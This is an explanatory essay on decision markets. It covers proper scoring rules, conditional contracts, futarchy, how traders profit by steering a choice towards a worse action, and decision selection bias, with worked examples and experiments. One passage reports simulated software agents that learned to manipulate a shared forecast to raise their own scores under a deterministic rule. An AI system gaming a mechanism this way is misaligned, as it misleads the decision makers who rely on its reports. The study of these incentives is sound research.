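# Decision markets: honest incentives, manipulation, and AI traders with a stake in the result

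## How a prediction market becomes a way to choose an action

A decision market is a betting market whose prices help somebody choose between actions. Suppose a company has to invest in either solar or wind power. Traders bet on whether solar would turn a profit if the company chose it, and separately on whether wind would, and the company compares the two prices before choosing. The economist Robin Hanson posted the idea on the web in April 1996. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) traces it to the older ideas that speculative markets are good at pooling what different people know and that information is valuable mainly because it improves particular decisions. Organisations were slow to try decision markets, which Hanson attributes to how political their decision making usually is. Trials have begun to appear only in the last few years.

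The scheme works only if traders earn the most by being right. Economists and statisticians long ago solved this problem for the simpler case where nobody uses the forecasts to make a decision, and decision markets use their methods.

### A price as a probability

A contract in an ordinary prediction market pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if avian flu is confirmed in the United States before 31 March 2011. To a trader who puts the chance at 30%, the contract is worth 30 cents on average. She buys if the price is 20 cents, expecting to gain 10 cents per contract, and sells if it is 45 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody sees enough profit in moving it further. This is why people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Wolfers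 and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, call such estimates "market-aggregated forecasts".

This reading is approximate because it assumes risk-neutral traders, who care only about their average winnings. A poultry farmer, for example, might pay extra for a contract that doubles as insurance. Market forecasts have still been fairly accurate. Hanson (2003) reports in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, came closer than major polls to US presidential results in about three-quarters of comparisons. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, which is encouraging but a small sample. None of these markets' prices were used to choose the action whose result traders were forecasting.

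### Paying for an honest forecast

A more direct way to get a probability is to ask one person for it and pay them based on their answer and what then happens. A formula for such payments is called a scoring rule. The obvious formula, which pays in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability r expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This rises with r, so she expects to earn the most by reporting 100%.

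The quadratic rule, which Brier introduced in 1950, cures this by charging for boldness:

S(p, w) = 2p(w) − Σ p(k)²

Here p is the forecast, w is the outcome that occurred, p(w) is the probability that the forecast gave to it, and the sum runs over every possible outcome k. For an event that either happens or does not, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance faces these scores:

| Reported chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
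|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Reporting 20 points above her belief lowers her expected score as much as reporting 20 points below it. In general, with a true belief q and a report r, the expected score is q² + (1 − q)² − 2(r − q)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero only when r equals q.

A rule with this property is strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true belief earns the highest expected payment. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) notes that a flat fee of $5 for any forecast is proper but not strictly proper, since an honest forecast earns as much as any other, and so gives no reason to be accurate. The quadratic rule also rewards research, because finding out the answer raises an honest forecaster's expected payment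 from 0.5, when they have no idea either way, to 1.

### Many forecasters, one forecast

With several forecasters, a sponsor who used a plain scoring rule would have to pay each of them and then somehow merge answers that disagree. Hanson's market scoring rule avoids both difficulties by keeping a single public forecast that anybody may change at any time. A trader who replaces the old forecast with a new one receives

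S(new forecast, w) − S(old forecast, w)

after the outcome w. In other words, as Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, explains it, each trader collects the payment for her own report and agrees to pay off the person who reported before her.

Suppose the public forecast is 50% and a trader believes the probability is 70%. If she moves the forecast to 70%, she gains 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 if the event happens and loses 0.48 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain 0.08 on average. Buying 0.8 of a $1 contract at an average price of 60 cents, halfway between the old price and the new one, would bring the same gain and loss. She can't change the score of the previous forecast, so subtracting it doesn't affect which report is best for her, and a strictly proper scoring rule therefore gives a strictly proper market.

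The sponsor's bill stays small. If a second trader now moves the forecast from 70% to 60%, the score for 70% cancels out of the accounts, and the sponsor owes only the difference between the scores for 60% and 50%. Starting from 50%, the sponsor can never lose more than 0.5 of whatever unit the scores are in, however many people trade. That modest subsidy does real work. On an exchange where traders can only win from one another, a rational person should wonder what the willing partner on the other side knows, and may decline to trade at all. The sponsor's money gives even a lone expert a reason to turn up. (Most companies that run such markets use a logarithmic formula in place of the quadratic one, but the principle is the same and the quadratic is easier to do by hand.)

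The argument for honesty covers the expected payment from a single report, but a trader who can trade more than once might gain by bluffing, as Chen and Pennock describe. Suppose the trader who believes 70% pushes the forecast down from 50% to 30%, at an expected loss of 0.24. If the others treat this as news and push the forecast down to 20%, she can then correct it to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.50. Her expected net gain of 0.26 is more than the 0.08 she would have expected from honesty. If nobody follows her down, she can still correct the forecast to 70% and end up with the same 0.08. Most of the theory of decision markets establishes honesty only for myopic traders, who maximize the expected payment for the current trade and ignore its effect on later ones. Hanson acknowledges this gap but argues that if trading settles to a point where nobody expects further changes, the final forecast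 should be what each trader would honestly report. This argument does not cover forecasts that are needed before trading settles.

### From forecasts to a choice

An ordinary market can price the chance of a war and the chance that a president wins re-election, but those two prices do not show how the chance of war depends on who wins. Hanson's 1996 web page *Policy Markets* addresses this problem with a conditional contract, using Bill Clinton's re-election as the example. The contract is a bet on war that is cancelled and refunded unless Clinton wins, so its price estimates the probability of war if he wins. The price of a second contract, which is refunded unless Clinton loses, estimates the probability of war under someone else, and voters can compare the two estimates.

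Refunds can be built into the tickets that traders bet with. A bank can exchange each dollar for two tickets, one worth $1 if Clinton wins and the other worth $1 if he loses. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of them will pay. A trader who wants to bet on war under Clinton stakes only the first kind of ticket and keeps the second. If Clinton loses, the staked tickets are worthless, but the kept ones pay in full, so the trader gets her money back. To make the bet possible, the bank also lets traders split each Clinton ticket into "Clinton and war" and "Clinton and no war". If a Clinton ticket sells for 60 cents and a Clinton-and-war ticket for 6 cents, the conditional probability of war if he wins is 6/60, or 10%. If a ticket on Clinton losing sells for 40 cents and a ticket on Clinton losing and war for 6 cents, the conditional probability of war if he loses is 6/40, or 15%.

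Hanson (1999), in *Decision Markets*, generalized this into a scheme for policy advice. One pair of contracts would compare the chance of less crime with and without gun control. Others would compare test scores with and without school vouchers, or a company's share price if its chief executive is dismissed or kept. Chen and colleagues describe the general form as a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. In their example, a company chooses between solar and wind energy, and market prices might imply a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. Someone who buys a wind contract at 40 cents gets 40 cents back if the company chooses solar. If it chooses wind, she gets $1 if the company makes a profit and nothing if it makes a loss.

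A decision rule turns the table into a decision. It takes the final prices and returns a choice, or a probability of each choice. The simplest is the highest-price rule, which selects the action with the best forecast, here solar. The rule uses the closing prices, so the last trader affects the choice directly, while earlier traders affect it only through later traders' responses.

The Iowa exchange came close to this in 1996. It listed contracts on the parties' vote shares in the presidential election, conditional on who became the Republican nominee. Contracts on candidates who lost the nomination became worthless instead of being refunded, but the conditional forecasts could still be calculated from the prices. The two contracts for Bob Dole, one paying the Republican share of the vote and one the Democratic share, together paid $1 if he won the nomination. Their combined price therefore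 gave his chance of being nominated, and each contract's share of that price gave the party's forecast share of the vote if he was. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, conclude that the exchange's prices had indicated that Dole was a weak candidate, and that Republicans could have used them to find a stronger one. The party nominated Dole anyway. The exchange had no decision rule linking its prices to the nomination, so its traders had little reason to think that their bets would determine the nominee.

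Hanson's most ambitious version, decision markets for government, does have a rule. He recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he named it "futarchy" soon after the 1999 work. In *Futarchy*, he proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps gross domestic product adjusted for health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would then bet on that measure conditional on adopting a proposed policy and conditional on rejecting it, and the proposal would become law whenever the market clearly favoured adoption. Voters would still control the goal, but no longer the policies used to reach it. The case for futarchy relies heavily on betting markets' good forecasting record, which comes almost entirely from markets whose prices aren't used to make decisions.

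### Prices in place of slow feedback

Conditional prices could be particularly useful to people making decisions about AI because they can stand in for feedback that has not arrived. A laboratory deciding whether to release a system, or a legislature weighing a licensing law, may wait years to see the consequences and have to make further decisions in the meantime. A conditional price is available at once and changes as traders learn more. Hanson wanted to demonstrate the idea on a much easier case. Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, recorded his wish to run markets on the share prices of large companies conditional on the chief executive leaving within the quarter, at a guessed cost of $1 million. It found these markets appealing partly because the consequences would show soon. Where the wait is long, traders' deposits sit idle, though Hanson suggests that traders could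 bet in shares of an index fund and so keep the investment return. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) cites a case where forecasts have already substituted for slow tests. The SCORE programme asked hundreds of researchers how likely 3,000 scientific studies were to replicate, when only a small fraction would ever get a real replication test. But a market needs an outcome that somebody can eventually check, and Chen and Pennock point out that nobody could check human extinction. Traders in a market on catastrophic risk would have to bet on some nearer and measurable substitute, and the price would be only as useful as that substitute.

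### Only one outcome comes to light

In an ordinary prediction market, every contract is settled, which means that someone officially determines the outcome and the winners collect. In a decision market, most contracts are never settled. A company that invests in solar will not find out what wind would have earned, so the traders who forecast wind get their money back however careful their forecasts were. Chen and colleagues liken a decision market to a collection of prediction markets, one for each action, of which only one ever produces an outcome. The quadratic rule rewarded honest forecasts from a forecaster who had no influence over which of them would count, but traders in a decision market have some influence because their forecasts help determine which action is chosen.

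A trader can therefore profit under the highest-price rule by steering the choice towards an action on which she expects to earn more, even if it is the worse action. Honest prices can also mislead. If the decision maker will learn something after the prices form, a conditional price reflects the circumstances in which people would choose the action as well as the action's effect. Hanson works through this problem in *Decision Selection Bias*. A trader may also have an outside stake, meaning that she gains or loses from the decision or the outcome apart from the market's payments. Hanson notes in *Conditional Markets* that getting the decision she wants may be worth more to such a trader than the money she loses on the trades. A trader with some power over the event, or over the measurement that settles the bet, can place the bet first and then make it pay off.

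## Why a trader can profit by steering the choice to a worse action

Chen and colleagues use an example to show that a trader may earn more by reporting dishonestly under the highest-price rule. Suppose the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making the company a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and only one trader has yet to trade. She agrees with the market about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. She does not care which technology the company picks and wants only to earn as much as she can from the market, which pays by the quadratic rule and refunds bets on the action not taken.

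If she reports honestly, she lowers the forecast for solar to 1/3 and leaves wind at 2/5. Wind now has the better forecast, so the company invests in wind instead of solar, the worse investment. She earns nothing for this, because the market refunds her solar bet and she did not change the forecast for wind.

She does better if she cuts solar to 1/3 and also reports that wind is certain to fail. The company then invests in solar, and nobody ever scores her report about wind. Her payment is the score for her solar forecast minus the score for the old one:

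| Result of investing in solar | Her probability | Score for her forecast | Score for the old forecast | Her payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1/3 | 1/9 | 7/9 | −2/3 |
| Loss | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1/9 | +2/3 |

She expects 2/9 on average, or about 0.22. By her own estimate, the company has given up a 40% chance of profit for a 33% chance. Any wind forecast below 1/3 would have had the same effect, so she could have told a smaller lie.

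Unlike a trader in an ordinary prediction market, a trader in a decision market can influence which old forecast's score the sponsor subtracts from hers. She therefore prefers the action whose forecast she has improved the most, which may not be the best action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a project manager who must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, so she has a reason to pretend that B is incompetent so that A is hired, even if A is a poor employee.

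### Why a better payment formula does not help

Othman and Sandholm (2010) were the first to analyse this incentive formally, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. They proved that if a decision rule is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice when given the same forecasts, no payment formula can be strictly proper for the forecasts of all the actions.

The proof uses two experts who both give solar a 2/3 chance of profit. One gives wind 2/5 and the other gives it 1/5. Under the highest-price rule, either expert's honest report leads the company to choose solar. Since the experts agree about solar, they must also agree on the average payment each report would bring. But a strictly proper formula would have to make each expert expect a higher payment from their own report than from the other's, which is impossible if they agree on both averages. The argument applies to any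 formula, however complicated, because it relies only on the fact that nobody will see how wind would have turned out.

Chen and colleagues extended Othman and Sandholm's result to every decision rule that can give some action zero probability. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the original result as showing that no strictly proper pair of payment and decision rules exists. That summary is too broad by itself, but the paper goes on to describe the exception, which is choosing partly at random and adjusting the payments.

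This result is fairly mild on its own, because an expert who forecasts wind carelessly does no harm if wind would have lost anyway. Othman and Sandholm also found a way to pay a single expert so that she names the best action and forecasts it honestly. But they proved a more troubling result for markets, which is that under the highest-price rule, traders can manipulate any automated market maker (a program that sets prices by formula and trades with anyone).

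### Overpricing the worse action

In their example, the prices for two actions, such as hiring developer A or developer B, are 80 cents and 20 cents. A trader believes the true chances of success are 80% and 75%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose buying each hundredth of a $1 contract raises its price by one cent.

If she traded honestly, she would raise B's price to 75 cents, the manager would still hire A, and she would only get her money back. Instead, she keeps buying until B's price is just above A's. By then she has spent 30 cents on 0.6 of a contract, at an average price of 50 cents per contract. The manager hires B. She estimates that her holding is now worth 45 cents, so she expects to gain about 15 cents. She expects to lose only an eighth of a cent on what she bought above 75 cents.

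The same strategy works against other pricing formulas. As long as buying raises the price gradually, she can buy most of her contracts for less than she thinks they are worth. If B is nearly as good as A, the amount she overpays at the end is too small to matter.

Suppose the next trader has the same beliefs and finds A at 80 cents and B slightly higher. She would earn nothing by simply selling B down to 75 cents, the price she thinks is right, because this would make A the favourite again and the market would refund her sale. The same is true of anyone after her, so even an endless line of well-informed traders might leave the manager with B. There is a small gap in this argument. A trader could make an eighth of a cent by first pushing A below 75 cents, so that B stays ahead while she sells it down. Somebody else could then profit by buying the underpriced A back up.

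Lowering A's price would have worked for the original manipulator too. If she had pushed A just below 75 cents and raised B only to 75, she would have expected to make slightly more than 15 cents, because the market refunds bets on A if the manager hires B. The trader in the solar and wind example lied this way. But others can undo such a lie more easily, because a trader who buys the underpriced contract makes that action the favourite again, so her purchase is not refunded and she expects to profit from it. Overpricing the worse action costs the manipulator a little more, but gives later traders much less reason to interfere.

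### How bad the chosen action can be

The pricing formula affects how much damage overpricing can do. Under the quadratic rule, the price rises in proportion to purchases, so the trader's average price is halfway between B's starting price and A's price. Overpricing B is therefore profitable only if B's true chance of success is above that midpoint. This means B must be at least half as likely to succeed as A, and their chances cannot differ by more than 50 percentage points.

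Othman and Sandholm showed that no such limit on the ratio exists for the more common logarithmic market maker. Its prices move very slowly near zero, so a trader can buy a great many cheap contracts before she reaches the expensive ones. The table shows how likely B must be to succeed for overpricing to pay, when A's chance is 80%:

| B's starting price | Price rises in proportion to purchases | Logarithmic market maker |
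|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 40.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 19% |
| One in a million | 40% | 11% |

In the last row, a trader could profit by replacing an action that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 11% of the time. This can happen only if the market was wildly wrong about B beforehand, so the extreme cases should be rare. The limits apply only to a trader who leaves A's price alone. If she lowers A's price instead, the refund covers the cost of the lie under any pricing formula, however bad B is.

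A company might try to avoid all this by dropping conditional contracts and basing its decision on the price of a single contract that pays $1 if the project succeeds. Othman and Sandholm found that no one trades in this kind of market. Suppose, for example, that everyone knows a project has a 90% chance of success with extra staff and a 30% chance without them, and that the company will add staff only if the price falls below 50 cents. At any price below 50 cents, the contract is worth 90 cents, so everyone wants to buy. At 50 cents or more, it is worth 30 cents, so everyone wants to sell. No price attracts both buyers and sellers, so the company learns nothing from the market.

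### How much depends on the assumptions

*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes the manipulator in Othman and Sandholm's result as neutral and fully informed. The solar and wind example also assumes that she trades last and has no earlier bets. Real traders often won't meet all of these conditions.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) points out that trading last matters because only the final forecaster knows what the final prices will lead the decision maker to do. Suppose the solar and wind trader pushes wind to zero and somebody then restores it to 2/5. The company invests in wind, so her false report counts and she expects to lose 0.32. If she instead lowers wind only to 32%, just under solar's 1/3, she expects to lose about 0.013 if somebody corrects it and to gain 0.22 if nobody does. This smaller lie is worth telling unless she puts the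 chance of a correction above roughly 95%. Uncertainty about who trades last therefore discourages big lies more than small ones.

A trader's earlier bets can give her a reason to be honest or a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues note that a forecast's score may not be settled until the market closes, so her old positions can affect what she wants the company to choose. If she had earlier raised wind from 5% to 40%, she would expect to earn 0.245 from that trade if the company chose wind, and nothing if it chose solar. That is more than the 0.22 she could get by lying, so she would now prefer to be honest. But a trader who had already made an honest correction to solar would expect to earn 0.22 from it only if the company chose solar, so she would have a reason to mislead the company even with nothing left to correct.

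Unlike a neutral trader, one who shares in the company's profits loses something when the company makes a worse choice. Suppose one unit of score pays $100, so the lie is worth about $22. The lie lowers the probability of profit by 1/15, so she would still lie unless a profitable investment were worth more than about $333 to her. A trader who wants one particular decision, whatever its merits, is a separate problem.

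Traders can discover this strategy by trial and error. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated software agents that learned to increase their own scores. The agents received private clues about the contents of two urns and took turns revising a shared forecast, which a decision maker then used to pick an urn. When the decision maker chose partly at random and payments were adjusted to suit, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. Under a deterministic rule they learned to manipulate the forecast, in line with the theory, although the decisions were still often surprisingly good.

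### What people did in an experiment

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people would manipulate a decision market when they had nothing to gain outside it. The participants were recruited in the US through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant knew the exact contents of two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. They traded with a logarithmic market maker on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. A computer played a decision maker who wanted a black ball but did not know what was in the urns. Each participant played eight rounds with different starting prices.

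The experimenters made manipulation as easy as they could. They tested everyone on the rules beforehand and excluded nearly half of the applicants. They displayed the expected payout in each market, so participants did not have to calculate it. Lying was the more profitable strategy in about half of the rounds, and on average manipulation returned five times as much as honesty. However, the stakes were small, and participants earned an average of about $2.50 for 15 minutes.

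In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone, each under one of four rules. The computer drew from both urns, chose one by a coin toss, chose the one with the higher price, or chose at random with odds that favoured the higher price. The table shows how often the prices pointed to the urn with fewer black balls, and how often the computer's rule would have chosen that urn:

| How the computer chose | Participants | Prices favoured the worse urn | Rule chose the worse urn |
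|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | n/a |
| Coin toss | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Random, favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |

Teschner and colleagues inferred manipulation from the distance between the final prices and the true chances, which participants knew. In rounds where lying was profitable, the higher-price rule increased the combined error for the two urns by nearly 6 percentage points compared with drawing from both. In the other rounds it made no significant difference, as one would expect if people were lying for profit. But the combined error was around 34 points even when nobody had a reason to lie, so most of the inaccuracy had other causes.

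The effect on decisions was also modest. The table understates it by averaging over all rounds, because half of them gave no reason to manipulate. In the other half, the study's regression implies that by the middle of the session the prices favoured the worse urn about 27% of the time under the higher-price rule, compared with 19% when the computer drew from both urns. The difference is only just statistically significant. The experiment shows that some people will mislead a decision maker purely to earn more from the market, but many won't, even when they have the last move and are shown what each urn would pay.

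Choosing partly at random left prices about as inaccurate as they were under the higher-price rule, and the randomness itself led to many more bad choices. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a deterministic rule serves the decision maker better. However, they say their random rule was meant only to weaken the incentive to manipulate. The experiment therefore did not test the full theoretical remedy, which adjusts the payments to remove that incentive.

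The second experiment put 186 people into pairs and compared the higher-price rule with the coin toss. In rounds where lying was profitable, the combined error was 0.6 points lower under the higher-price rule, and the prices did not favour the worse urn significantly more often. The standard error was 5 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 10-point reduction in error to a 9-point increase. That range includes the increase of just under 8 points found in the same comparison among people trading alone, so the data are too weak to support Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that adding a second trader eliminates manipulation.

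A second trader makes manipulation riskier, since she can profit by restoring the price of an action that somebody has pushed down. A manipulator can avoid this risk by waiting until the last second to trade, which the fixed closing time in the experiment allowed. Teschner and colleagues describe similar behavior on the American Civics Exchange, a political forecasting market that awarded monthly prizes according to current prices. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

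Habit may explain some of the honesty in the experiment. The researchers knew exactly how to manipulate the market, but they still felt tempted to trade honestly in practice runs because investors are so used to pushing prices towards what they believe. They think most participants in company markets will be experts in the subject but not in trading tricks. They also warn that a larger, more open market is more likely to attract people who are experts in both, and that larger rewards could encourage manipulation that their small payments did not.

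## Why conditional prices can differ from the effects of the actions

Conditional prices can mislead a decision maker even when every trader is honest. Suppose Ann commutes by train, and each morning her friends bet on whether she will catch it. One market counts only if she takes a taxi to the station and the other only if she takes the bus. She takes a taxi whenever she is running late, which is half the time, but her friends can't tell which days those are. Her chances of catching the train are:

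| | Running late | In good time | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Bus | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A taxi is better for Ann on every kind of day. But the taxi bets count only on days when she is late, so a $1 taxi contract is worth 60 cents. The bus bets count only on the other days, so a $1 bus contract is worth 80 cents. Someone who chose the option with the higher price would therefore send her by bus.

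Her friends' price of 60 cents is the correct probability that Ann catches the train given that she chooses a taxi, which statisticians write as P(success | taxi). An adviser needs the probability that she would catch it if somebody made her take a taxi whatever the circumstances, which is written P(success | do(taxi)) and is 75%. Hanson calls the gap between the two decision selection bias, because the decision selects the cases in which the bets count.

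A different payment formula would not help, because nobody will see how well a taxi would do on days when Ann is in good time. As in the solar and wind example, no formula can test a forecast about something that nobody will see.

### What a decision reveals

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares conditional prices to observational studies. One example was a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the difference was probably due to the risk that NATO and Russian planes might clash. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to send tanks as well. The prices therefore could not show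 how much of the difference the no-fly zone itself would cause.

Sometimes the outcome causes the decision. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, emissions will be higher in the cases where the treaty passes, even if it has no effect. A market can rule this out by having the decision come before the outcome. For example, it might forecast a company's share price in two years' time, conditional on the chief executive leaving within the next month. But the decision and the outcome can still share a hidden cause. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who has just bought the company may hate the chief executive enough to fire him and then ruin the company out of spite. The firing would then predict a lower share price, however terrible the chief executive was.

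The gap can also appear when an action clearly causes the outcome. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* imagines a law that might encourage Americans to buy Crocs. Without the law, sales have a 5% chance of reaching some target. The law would raise this chance by either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal probability, and the president will commission a study and sign only if it finds that the increase is 5 points. The price conditional on the law is therefore 10%, although imposing the law without a study would give a 9% chance on average. Here the price overstates the law's expected benefit because the president signs only if the law has the larger effect.

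An error of one point would rarely change a decision, but Hanson gives an example where the bias reverses the advice. Speculators know only the range of values that a company's shares might have with and without its chief executive, while the board knows the exact values. On average, the shares would be worth more if the board dismissed him, but the conditional price is higher if he stays. Hanson constructed this example as a worst case, and concludes from diagrams of many other patterns that the problem is rare. The diagrams show that a reversal needs a particular pattern of values, but not how often real decisions have that pattern.

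Political advice based on market prices faces the same difficulty. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, estimated that the candidate Graham Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The post inferred this from how the price of a Democratic win moved with the price of Platner dropping out. It acknowledged assuming that the news behind these movements mainly changed his chance of dropping out and did not separately change the party's prospects. The post suggested that it would be better to trade conditional contracts directly than to infer their prices, but the contracts could still suffer from selection bias. If Platner would leave only after a scandal that also hurt his replacement, the price of a Democratic win conditional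 on his leaving would understate the benefit of persuading him to go now.

### Good news and good effects

Anders, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, set out the general problem in 2015. In Anders's example, American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while Kim Jong Un threatens a nuclear attack. Everyone knows that the choice of president won't affect the chance of an attack. But a rebellion may overthrow Kim before the election, and Clinton is more likely to win if he survives. There are seven equally likely cases:

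| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 cases, 1 attack | 2 cases, 1 attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 case, no attack | 2 cases, no attack |

Choosing one candidate over the other doesn't change the chance of an attack, which is 2/7. But an attack follows in one of the three cases where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the conditional prices are about 33 cents for Clinton and 25 cents for Bush. A voter who wanted to avoid an attack would wrongly see a reason to choose Bush.

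Philosophers would say that a voter who acted on these prices was following evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy follows the evidential theory. Hanson had already linked selection bias to Newcomb's problem, the standard case in which the theories disagree, in lecture slides from 2002. In that problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more, but people who take only the closed box usually find the million. A contract that pays $1 if you find the million would therefore cost almost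 $1 conditional on taking one box and almost nothing conditional on taking both, so futarchy would take one.

Traders have to estimate the conditional probability, whatever their views about decision theory. Even a trader who firmly believes in causal reasoning wins or loses according to what happens when her bets count.

The label is a little unfair to evidential decision theory. Someone who follows the theory uses everything she knows. Ann knows whether she is late, and given that knowledge, taking a taxi is both better evidence that she will catch the train and a better way to catch it. Her friends' prices are misleading because her friends don't know whether she is late. Decision markets can therefore mislead people even about ordinary choices on which evidential and causal decision theory agree.

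### The coin market

Dynomight later proposed a betting game to demonstrate the bias, and in 2025 Bolton Bailey ran it on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. Traders could bet on whether each of two coins would land heads. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was 24 hours before the markets closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

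On the information available at the start, A was the better coin by one percentage point. But someone buying a contract on B could expect a refund in most of the cases where B was bad. Call the price of the contract p. If B always lands heads, its price should rise to almost $1 after the reveal, so Bailey flips it and the buyer gains 1 − p. If B always lands tails, its price should collapse, so Bailey flips A and refunds the buyer. Let c be the chance that B's market is cancelled in this way if B is tails. The buyer then loses p only in the remaining 1 − c of those cases, and breaks even when

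0.59(1 − p) = 0.41(1 − c)p

which gives

p = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

The price rises quickly with the chance of a refund:

| Chance of a refund if B is tails | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

Coin A stays at 60 cents throughout because the reveal gives no information about A. A refund chance of just over 4% is therefore enough to make the worse coin more expensive.

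B's price rose to about 90 cents, according to the Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. If traders cared only about their expected winnings, this price implies that they put the chance of a refund at about 84%. They may have allowed for somebody distorting the final prices, or they may not have wanted to tie up their play money for a small gain. Another user created more markets based on the two coins' prices to try to correct the discrepancy, but it remained.

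The test confirmed Dynomight's prediction about prices before the reveal, but it did not show the market making a bad decision. B turned out to be the heads coin, so flipping it was the right choice. If B had been the tails coin, its price should have collapsed in the final day and Bailey would have flipped A, which would also have been right. The early prices would have misled only someone who used them to choose a coin before the reveal. The test was also a single market without real money, and the traders could have read Dynomight's prediction beforehand.

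The newsletter accepts the result but argues that the game was artificial because traders knew the exact odds and that decisive information would arrive before the market closed, and because the market's prices determined which coin counted. Only the expected information is essential to the bias. The formula works just as well with rough guesses in place of 0.59 and 0.41, and a human judge who waited for the reveal and then chose the better coin would create the same bias. It is also normal for a company to expect a test result or a legal opinion before it makes a decision.

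Manifold users soon tried a more favourable test, in which a market chose their moves in a best-of-seven game of rock paper scissors. Their opponent, known as Tumbles, committed to a move before each round of betting and could bet until 12 hours before the close. The market won 4–3. Random play would win such a match about half the time, so the result is very weak evidence for futarchy.

### Price, information, decision

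Dynomight described a version of the game with no fixed closing date in response to the objection that the final choice was right. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. Otherwise nothing happens.

The market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal, so if B is tails the buyer has a 50% chance of a refund, and the formula gives a price of 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B even though A is better. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be much larger, because by the same calculation B would be more expensive than A even if it had only a 43% chance of being the heads coin.

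Hanson agrees that both games produce badly biased prices and that basing decisions on those prices would be a mistake. He replies that in both games, prices form first, then information arrives, and then somebody uses that information to decide, but he thinks real decision markets can feasibly avoid this order. He discussed the problem in a 1999 talk and published remedies in 2006.

One of his remedies is to let people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market, or to publish the information. If Ann told her friends each morning whether she was late, and was now willing to follow the prices instead of her habit, the prices on a late day would be 60 cents for the taxi and 20 cents for the bus, and both would be correct. In a company, letting informed people trade means letting executives and their advisers bet on decisions they influence, which many companies would be reluctant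 to do.

Another remedy is to announce that a decision is coming shortly before making it, so that traders need not worry that it will depend on later news. Hanson would measure prices over a short period known in advance, and would pay traders more for information just before that period to draw out anything they were holding back. This is hard to combine with the unannounced closing time that the American Civics Exchange adopted to stop last-minute manipulation. Dynomight's second game also closes at a random time, and the bias lasts until the close because traders never know whether the reveal will come first. Averaging prices over Hanson's short period might make a last-second trade less effective without hiding the date, but a manipulator could still trade throughout the period.

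If a decision maker does not know when she will want to decide, Hanson suggests a separate market at each possible moment with three options: choose A, choose B, or wait. A contract on choosing B now would cost 59 cents, since nobody could learn anything between the pricing and the choice. If the reveal is certain to come and waiting does no harm, waiting gives a 59% chance of a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of having to use coin A, for an 84% chance of heads overall. The market would correctly favour waiting. However, traders would have to form new prices every time the decision maker might act.

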